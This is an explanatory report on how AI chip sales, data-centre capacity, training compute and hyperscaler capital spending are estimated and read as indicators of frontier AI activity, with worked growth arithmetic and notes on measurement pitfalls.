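# Trends in AI Computing Power, Investment and Deployment as Indicators of Frontier Activity

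## What the indicators count and why people watch them

Training and running the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips and the money to buy them. The few companies working at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), are called *frontier developers*. *Frontier activity* is the work of training, testing and deploying the best models of the day. Outsiders cannot observe this work directly, so they track related figures such as sales of AI chips, spending on data centres, revenue from AI products and numbers of users. These indicators fall into three groups (compute, investment and deployment), and people read them as signs of how much is going on at the frontier.

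Chip sales, bond issues and subscriptions happen at different times and often involve different companies. Many misreadings start when readers forget which of these a figure counts.

### From money to models and back

A developer, or a cloud company from which it rents, raises money to pay for chips and the data centres that house and power them. The developer uses the chips for training and research, which produce new models, and for *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Inference earns revenue, and investors provide the next round of money because of that revenue or the expectation of it.

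Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went through nearly every step in 2025 and 2026. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, describes the deal in detail. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure spending, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Annualised revenue, or *run rate*, is recent monthly or quarterly revenue scaled to a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if the payments stop. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the sale, promised to absorb part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Separate loans of about $15.2 billion pay for five data-centre projects, where Google guarantees part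 of the rent.

By May 2026 Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion. Broadcom and two of the investment firms were already describing the chip deal as the first in a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier developers.

The announcement came in 2025 and much of the debt in early 2026, but the lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with some $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chip orders can take as long to fill. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business would install 2 million more of its processors, with deliveries running to about the middle of 2028. This quarter's chip deliveries therefore reflect decisions made a year or two ago, and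 if a lender changes its mind today, the effect may not appear in chip counts for some time.

### Where each measurement comes from

| Link in the loop | What outsiders can measure | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Bonds, loans, share sales, borrowing costs | Investment |
| Chip purchases and construction | Capital expenditure in company accounts | Investment |
| Chip deliveries | Number and computing power of chips sold | Compute |
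| Data centres | Power and computing capacity of known sites | Compute |
| Training and research | Training compute of known models, often an estimate | Compute |
| Inference | Users and volume of use | Deployment |
| Revenue | Reported sales and run rates | Deployment |

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Most of the AI capex people quote comes from the *hyperscalers*, the few very large owners of cloud and data-centre capacity: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and often Oracle. Compute figures usually come in *H100-equivalents*, which express any chip's computing power as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, a chip very widely used in 2023 and 2024. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model.

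The same data centre can appear in several of these series. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion in capital costs, 1.1 gigawatts of power and roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings.

None of the series measures frontier activity, and one clear reason is that most AI chips are probably used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta still gives less than half of the total. Google directs about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as Google's own enterprise products. Outside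 estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's compute went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI rightly calls these figures more tentative than its usual work, but the shares would have to be badly wrong for total AI compute to be a good proxy for frontier activity.

Leading developers' computing power also grows at a different rate from the world total. By the same estimates, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and their share grows by a third each year, it will double in about two and a half years. Growth in the world total could slow noticeably in that time without any slowdown at the frontier.

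A developer's chip count also depends on whether it covers the chips the developer owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a large site in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user, so a table of owners and a table of users would list the same chips under rival developers. Even a perfect count of one developer's chips would not show how many were used to train new models and how many to serve customers.

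Training compute is the most direct indicator of frontier activity, but it is hard to measure because developers disclose too little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest models. Analysts estimate compute from hardware and running time, or from the model's design and data. When neither method works, they infer it from benchmark scores. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't be used as evidence that more compute produced higher scores.

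Deployment figures lag behind research activity. Revenue measures what customers pay for finished models, so a developer could double its research effort for months before customers noticed any change.

Agreement between the families of indicators is sometimes confirmation, but part of it can come from shared data. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's reported revenue and estimated prices. When chip counts and chip spending rise together, this is partly because the counts are calculated from revenue.

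### Growth arithmetic

A *stock* is the amount that exists at a given date, and a *flow* is the amount added over a period. If a company with 100 chips buys 50 one year and 40 the next, its purchases (the flow) fall by a fifth while its stock rises from 150 to 190, so "AI compute is down" and "AI compute is up" would both be defensible headlines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives both quarterly sales and a running total, but neither exactly measures the number of chips operating, because delivered chips take time to install. By the end of 2025, buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating.

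*Nominal* amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and *real* amounts are. If spending goes from $100 to $110 while prices rise 4%, nominal growth is 10% and real growth is about 5.8%. AI chips need a further correction because a dollar buys more computing power each year. Epoch AI puts the trend in this *price-performance* at a 49% gain per year since 2023, in constant 2025 dollars. At that rate, real spending on chips could fall by 25% in a year and still buy about 12% more computing power (0.75 × 1.49 = 1.12).

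Fast growth is easiest to state as a yearly factor. A factor of 2.5 takes 100 to 250 after one year and to 625 after two. That is a rise of 150% a year, which people often misreport as 250%. To turn a yearly factor *g* into a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For *g* = 2.5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months, which is Epoch AI's current figure for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. For *g* = 5, its figure for the training compute of frontier language models, the doubling time is 5.2 months. This difference of about four months has a large effect over three years, with growth of about 16 times at the slower rate and 125 times at the faster one.

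Charts of such series normally use a *logarithmic scale*, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady growth by a constant factor makes a straight line on this scale, and a slowdown shows as a bend. On an ordinary scale, the same steady growth makes a curve that seems to shoot up in the last year or two, whichever year the chart ends. But a logarithmic scale can make large falls look minor. A 20% drop, which would bankrupt some suppliers, takes up only about 3% of the height of an axis that runs from 1 to 1,000.

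### Trends, and three different cycles

The *structural component* of a series is its trend, which is driven by lasting causes such as better technology and durable demand. The *cyclical component* is the part that rises and falls around the trend and tends to reverse. Suppose the trend would take sales from 100 to 250 in a year, and they reach 200. Sales have doubled, but they are 20% below trend. Nobody can observe the 250, so it has to be estimated, and two careful people can disagree about whether sales are in a slump or the trend itself has slowed.

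People also say "the cycle" as if there were one. At least three bear on AI figures, and they need not turn together.

The general *business cycle* concerns the whole economy. In the United States, the conventional dates for its peaks and troughs come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research body. A recession runs from a peak to a trough, and an expansion runs from a trough to the next peak. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it weighs depth, breadth and duration together. Wall's *How Economists Define and Determine Recessions* quotes the classic definition, which describes business cycles as "recurrent but not periodic" and lasting from more than a year to ten or twelve years.

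The *investment and credit cycle* can be confined to one industry. While lenders expect AI revenue to cover the repayments, they lend freely and borrowers build. When lenders begin to doubt it, loans cost more and the weakest borrowers stop building. *Neoclouds*, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, are among the most exposed because they depend on outside finance. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports that private loans to AI-related firms have grown from near zero to over $200 billion outstanding. A later BIS analysis, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, adds that much of the borrowing is not on the balance sheets of the companies that benefit from it, so their published accounts understate it.

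Some of the money also returns to the company it came from. Nvidia owns shares in AI companies and lends to them, and they buy its chips, as NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) explains. Chip sales therefore depend partly on Nvidia's willingness to finance its customers.

This cycle can turn while the wider economy grows. When AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the latest reported quarter. But the cycle and the economy are not fully separate, because AI investment was part of that growth. Aldasoro and colleagues found that when earlier investment booms in mining, oil, property and computing ended, GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average.

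The *product cycle* is the shortest of the three and has little to do with confidence or credit. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it keeps to an "annual product cadence". Sales of an old chip shrink as its successor arrives, and sales of the successor may take a quarter or two to appear in the accounts. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 buyers were spending about fifty times as much on the GB300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems, as on the H100 and H200 combined. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI saw hints of slower growth in new computing capacity, but they were not statistically significant. It also noted that Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not yet booked any sales of it. A gap between generations could explain all of the apparent slowdown.

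Nvidia (2026) told its shareholders, "This is not a normal upgrade cycle," claiming that the growth is structural. The claim may be right, though Nvidia is also the company with the most to gain if customers believe it.

### Who uses the figures

Forecasters use these indicators to judge how soon more capable models may arrive and whether the growth behind them can continue. Epoch AI says it counts chips mainly to understand AI progress and its effects on society, not to do financial analysis, so it focuses more on computing power than on profit margins.

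Investors use the indicators to decide whether to buy shares in a chipmaker, or lend to a neocloud and at what rate. They watch for changes in planned spending as much as for spending itself. Late in 2026, NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* reported one broker's view that the next big test for Asian chip suppliers would be the hyperscalers' first capex plans for 2027, due in late January. Deployment figures can also move chipmakers' shares. In early December, AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8% in a day after a report that OpenAI's run rate was nearly 20% below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*, although there was other bad news for chipmakers that week.

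Governments have at least two uses for the series. Central banks need to know how much of a country's growth depends on AI construction and who would lose money if it stopped, while officials who enforce export controls need to know where the chips went. An entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though trade data alone can't confirm it.

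Safety researchers use these figures mostly because they lack better information. They want to know what developers are training, how they test it and how much time remains before the next large step in capability, since that affects which problems to work on first. Stanford HAI warns that growing secrecy limits outsiders' ability to audit development or check safety claims. Outsiders can still estimate compute without a developer's permission.

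If chip sales fall 20% next quarter, analysts first have to establish whether the change is in dollars or computing power, in new purchases or the installed total, and in the whole market or the part that frontier developers use. They then have to find the cause, which could be a recession, a shortage of credit, buyers waiting for the next chip, or a lasting change in demand. Working out what the fall means for safety is a separate task, and the hardest. A developer short of money might train fewer models, or it might keep training and cut testing, and its chip purchases could look the same either way.

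## Measuring computing power: chips, data centres and training runs

Outsiders can estimate AI computing power when chipmakers sell the chips, when a data centre installs them, or when a developer uses them to train a model. Epoch AI publishes estimates for all three. The estimates become less reliable as they get closer to frontier activity, because chipmakers have to report their revenue and satellites can see large data centres, but developers can keep the size of a training run secret.

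### Counting chips from revenue

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips the company has sold. It starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $115.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. Removing networking equipment leaves $102.3 billion, of which perhaps 1% to 5% is software and cloud services. The institute then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

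Price is the least certain input to estimates of chip sales, because large buyers get discounts and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers that contain much more than the chip. Epoch AI allows for a price of $25,000 to $32,000 for each H100 or H200 sold in 2024. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 649,000 of them in the second quarter of that year, with a 90% interval of 552,000 to 762,000.

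Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the method in late 2025. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates are good for a count built from revenue and press reports, but the error was larger for Blackwell, and the newer chip matters more for detecting a change in trend.

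The Hopper match is also less independent than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that after the team fixed a bug in its Nvidia code, its Hopper count seemed too high against Nvidia's own figure. The team then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back to almost where it had been. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a model, but Nvidia's figure can't fully test the price assumptions because it helped to set them.

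Estimating Google's chip purchases takes more steps, because Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that 65% to 70% of such revenue came from custom processors. Subtracting other customers' purchases leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI calculates a TPU's price from its estimated manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $2,500.

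The median price estimate for the TPU v7 is $12,000. Two outside estimates are close to this, but one research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

Estimates for China are rougher still. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, so different definitions could explain some of the fourfold gap.

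### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

To add up the computing power of different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An 8-bit operation uses eight binary digits for each value, and using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. A TPU v7 is worth about 2.3 H100s on this measure, while the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, is worth about 0.15. The estimated 224,000 H20s that Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2024 added 33,000 H100-equivalents to the world total.

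The choice of 8 bits usually makes little difference to the comparison, because halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's peak speed across manufacturers. Ignoring memory is a bigger problem. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. A developer serving long conversations would much prefer the H200. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is approximate and works best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

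The unit also leaves out networking. A hundred thousand chips with fast connections can train one very large model, while the same chips scattered over fifty sites would struggle to. Both count as the same number of H100-equivalents. An idle chip also counts as much as a busy one. The running total includes chips that owners have since retired, though sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of it.

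Epoch AI's method can also misdate a downturn. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI converts them by assuming constant sales within each fiscal quarter. If Nvidia's sales stopped on 1 October, sales for the fiscal quarter from August to October would fall by a third. The method would spread that fall evenly over the three months, so the chart would show sales dropping in August.

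### The TPU jump of 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's TPU shipments had risen by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. It's tempting to subtract 65 from 100 and conclude that the chips got 35% better, but growth factors multiply:

2.00 / 1.65 = 1.21

Computing power per chip rose by about 21%, from roughly 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, but most of the growth in total computing power came from more chips. The 21% estimate is uncertain because the published figures are rounded. If the number of chips rose by 60% to 70% and total computing power by a factor of 1.9 to 2.1, the gain per chip could be between 12% and 31%.

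An average of 2.5 is above the TPU v7's 2.3, so the shipments probably included a newer chip. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* supports this, reporting that Broadcom began production shipments of the next-generation TPU 8i in its fiscal third quarter. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue for that quarter at $16.7 billion. An estimate based on that revenue needs a price for every model, and the new chip makes it less certain because outsiders know least about the prices of chips that have just come out.

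Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, but this one jump is too little evidence to project that rate. TPU figures are likely to move in steps because TPU factories switch quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's changeovers take several quarters.

### Estimating data centres from above

Chip sales don't show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre hub describes a second approach, which starts with individual data centres. Epoch finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research. It then uses commercial satellite images, permits and company statements to model each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

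Analysts can use a data centre's electrical power to estimate how many chips it holds. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside the building gives a rough idea of how much power the chips inside can draw. The next step is to convert that power into a number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a simplified example in which OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s, which use 1,500 watts each once installed, and older A100s, which use 1,000 watts. If OpenAI's new chips match that sales mix, the H100s get 60 megawatts and the A100s get 40, enough for 40,000 of each.

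This assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matches Nvidia's overall sales, but a leading developer may well get the newest chips first. If all 100 megawatts powered H100s, OpenAI would have about 67,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 53,000 with the even mix.

The same problem is greater for projections. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry for a single site in Nebraska, puts current capacity at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $9 billion. The projection for the third quarter of 2028 is 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Computing power would grow by a factor of 4.5 while electrical power grew by two thirds, and the difference comes almost entirely from the assumption that chips will be much more efficient. The megawatt figures are more reliable than the H100-equivalents, particularly for future dates.

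Epoch AI generally gives its estimates of present capacity an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which for Omaha would mean about 130,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The user's identity can also be a guess, and the Omaha entry lists Google DeepMind as a speculative user.

Scaling up from a few sites to a whole fleet adds further error, as the count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips showed. The institute estimated that two Amazon sites built for Anthropic held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then guessed what share of Amazon's total those sites held, which gave a first estimate of 2.5 million chips. In a dataset note from late January 2026, Epoch AI was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million. Eight days later, Amazon announced that a little over 1.4 million chips had "landed". The count at the two sites may have been about right, since a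 million out of 1.4 million is plausible, but the estimate for the rest was much too high. The institute now uses Amazon's number and discloses how far off its own estimate was.

Coverage has also changed quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database started with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Much of the enormous growth in the tracked total between these dates therefore comes from new entries in the database. The remaining 56% is probably not a random sample, because large sites are easier to find.

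A June 2026 version of the underlying table also contains a row named "TEST for cooling quantities", with exactly the same dates and capacities as Google Omaha. The row appears to be left over from a trial of the cooling model. Including it when adding up capacity would count Omaha twice.

Other trackers reach different results. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders can't easily find out why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and that Epoch AI's public documentation doesn't describe in detail how to analyse the satellite images.

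### The record for the largest site

The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. It is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates has 1.5 million. In June, Epoch AI had expected the site to have 1.1 million from July, so either the site grew quickly or the earlier estimate was low.

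The record for power capacity has risen more slowly, doubling every ten months. The difference comes from more efficient chips. If computing power doubles every seven months and electrical power every ten, computing power per watt doubles about every 23 months (1/7 − 1/10 = 3/70). Electrical power figures alone would therefore understate the growth in computing.

Known plans fall slightly short of the seven-month pace. If that pace continued, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but the largest that Epoch AI projects for that date is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies can expand their plans and some may be building sites that no tracker has found.

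Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres. The buildings might not be networked together, so the largest site is not necessarily the largest computer.

### Estimating a training run

There are two standard ways to estimate the arithmetic that went into a trained model. The first needs to know the model and its data:

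training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each parameter, the chips use about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, and about 4 to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

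Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. If the model in this example used 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token, entering the full trillion would overstate the compute by a factor of 20.

The second method needs to know the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

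10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The estimate would be 2.6 × 10²⁶ at 30% utilisation and 4.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%. A mistake about the number format would cause a larger error. If the developer trained with 16-bit numbers but the analyst used the chip's 8-bit speed, the estimate would be about twice the true figure.

Agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the estimate is right, because they share few inputs. The run in this example could train a model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token on about 58 trillion tokens. If the developer's paper described a similar model size and token count, an analyst could be fairly confident in the estimate.

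Analysts also need to know which work the total includes. Some figures cover only the main run, and others add later training stages. Both usually leave out failed runs and the many smaller experiments that come before the main run, although these are also frontier activity.

The example also shows why it is hard to infer the size of a training run from the size of a data centre. At the same utilisation, a site with the capacity of Colossus 2 could finish those 100 days of work in about a week, if all its chips could work together. Outsiders can see that the site exists, but they can't tell whether a run there lasts one week or six months, or whether it uses one building or all of them.

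### Current growth rates

Epoch AI and its related datasets give these rates, with doubling times converted to yearly factors:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Total available AI computing power | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | Since mid-2024 |
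| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |

The top two rows are consistent, although their rates differ. One measures a flow and the other a stock, and the second period includes 2023, when new capacity grew by a factor of about 6. The choice of starting date can change these rates considerably, so a rate quoted without one is incomplete.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× per year, which compounds to between 64 and 216 times over three years. Most individual chip-sales estimates have a 90% interval of about 1.5 times in either direction, though growth rates can be more accurate than the estimates behind them. If an analyst overestimates chip prices by 20% every quarter, every count is too low by the same proportion and the growth rate is unaffected. The growth rate is distorted when the error changes, which is most likely when a new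 generation of chips arrives at an unfamiliar price. The latest quarter often attracts the most interest and has the least reliable price.

### Missing figures for recent models

The rate of 5× per year describes the early 2020s much better than 2026. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a summary on Epoch AI's site in July 2026. That run was for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If the trend had continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

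Without compute figures for the closed models of 2026, nobody outside the companies knows whether such a run took place. The public record could have stood for a year because growth slowed or because whoever broke it did not disclose it, and the published figures are equally consistent with both. The companies that can afford the largest runs are among those that disclose least, so the largest known run is best read as a lower bound on the largest actual run.

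Open models fill only part of the gap. Anyone can download them and count their parameters, but the first method also requires the number of training tokens, and the second requires knowing what hardware was used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that developers often don't say which chips they used. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, is widely reported to train on Huawei chips but has not confirmed this in its model documentation.

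Data on training runs could therefore show no sign of a downturn throughout its course, or show a plateau that only reflects secrecy. Chip sales and data centres are less direct measures of frontier activity, but they are much better evidence for the most recent year.

### When useful capacity grows faster than raw compute

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. At those rates, agent capacity doubles about every 5.5 months and computing power about every 8.7 months. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier (4.6 / 2.6 = 1.77).

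The difference comes from what chips do when they run an agent. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. On a long task, this reading can take more time than the arithmetic. More memory and faster connections between chips then help more than faster arithmetic does. Nvidia has improved both. Each B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than a B200, and most Blackwell chips come in racks that link 72 of them. The 8-bit rating doesn't measure either improvement.

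The 4.6 figure comes from the institute's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes as a comparison of hardware that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. The result depends on the kind of work chosen, so it does not apply to training or short chats. Software also affects the result. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a separate benchmark that tests different chips on long, multi-turn coding sessions, partly because fixed benchmarks quickly go out of date.

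Slower growth in raw computing power would therefore be a poor guide to how much work agents could do. If growth fell from 2.6× to 2× per year while the hardware kept improving for agents at the same rate, capacity to run agents would still grow by about 3.5× per year.

Computing capacity may still fall short of demand, even as it grows faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that a shortage is probably near if current trends continue, above all for the long tasks that agents perform. It predicts that access to the best models will become more expensive and that everyday users will shift to smaller ones.

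### Checking a compute figure

- Find out whether the figure counts chips sold, installed or in use, and whether it is a stock or a flow.
- Look at the unit. H100-equivalents suit questions about training better than questions about inference, and megawatts say nothing about which chips are inside.
- Separate what someone observed (revenue, cooling equipment, a company's announcement) from what they assumed (prices, chip mix, utilisation).
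- Make sure that the coverage was the same at both dates before calling a difference growth.
- Ask whether a new chip generation arrived during the period. If it did, wait another quarter or two before calling a jump or a dip a trend.
- Compare the change with the stated uncertainty, allowing for errors that affect both dates equally.
- For a training run, find out who disclosed the inputs. If nobody did, treat the number as a guess, and treat a missing number as no evidence of a slowdown.

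## Measuring investment: from reported spending to real capacity

Listed companies report capital spending every quarter under accounting rules, so it is easier to observe than chip counts or training compute, which outsiders have to estimate from many guessed inputs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined third-quarter capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That total is a fairly reliable measure of dollars spent but a much weaker measure of how much AI computing the four companies added, because some of the money went on robots and satellites, some paid for buildings that have no chips in them yet, and some covered higher prices.

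### Bought, leased and rented capacity

A company that needs servers can buy them, lease them, or pay another company to run them. Only purchases always count as capital expenditure (capex). *Cash capex* is what a company pays for property and equipment during a reporting period. It leaves out *finance leases*, which accountants treat much like purchases because they typically cover most of an asset's useful life.

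Companies differ in whether and how they count finance leases in capex. Meta (2026) includes principal payments (repayments of the amount financed) as it makes them. A company could instead count the full value of the equipment when the lease starts. If a company leases $10 billion of servers for five years, the same computing capacity could add $10 billion to its first-year capex (full value), about $2 billion (principal payments) or nothing (cash purchases only).

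Sources give different figures for Amazon's third-quarter capex. Fitzgerald reports $78.7 billion, including finance leases. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), from a German investors' site, gives $77.3 billion, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives $75.8 billion. The lowest figure is probably net of what Amazon received from equipment sales and incentives, since Amazon (2026) subtracts both when it calculates free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. The middle figure is probably the gross amount Amazon paid. The highest figure is only 4% above the lowest, but an analyst who took one quarter from one source and the next quarter from another could still find a small change that didn't happen or miss one that did.

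The gap is larger in dollars over nine months. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies is over $515 billion, while a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), counts only purchases of property and equipment and gets $496.7 billion. The two counts agree for Alphabet and differ by only $2.7 billion for Meta ($85.8 billion and $83.1 billion), so most of the difference must come from Amazon and Microsoft.

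Ordinary rentals don't count toward the tenant's capex. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet was renting more expensive cloud capacity from other companies because it couldn't get enough of its own. This increased Alphabet's usable computing power and its running costs, but the machines' owners recorded the capex.

Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion in total. It will start paying to lease the finished sites in 2028 and 2029. Its share of the cost is about $8.2 billion, and Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even that will appear in Meta's reported capex. The other $32.8 billion presumably won't, although Meta will use the buildings.

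Companies also disclose spending that they have promised but not yet made. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. The purchase commitments are more than four times its planned capex for 2026, but they can't be added to capex because they stretch over many years and include energy and inventory. If Alphabet's managers lost confidence in demand, they would probably stop signing new commitments well before they stopped paying for old ones, so a change of plan could appear in the commitments earlier than in capex.

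### Calendar years and company forecasts

The table gives the four largest spenders' results and their *guidance*, the amount a company tells investors it expects to spend. The quarterly figures and the guidance follow Fitzgerald's definitions, except for Microsoft's quarterly figure, which comes from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. The nine-month figures are the Turkish report's count of cash purchases.

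| Company | Q3 2026 capex | Cash purchases, January to September | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $175.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $132bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $106bn | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $83.1bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | $497bn | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

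Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026 was the first of its fiscal 2027. The $170 billion in the table is for the calendar year. Confusing the two can cause a large error when spending is growing quickly. If a company's capex grows steadily by 80% a year, a twelve-month period that starts six months later contains about 34% more spending (the square root of 1.8 is 1.34).

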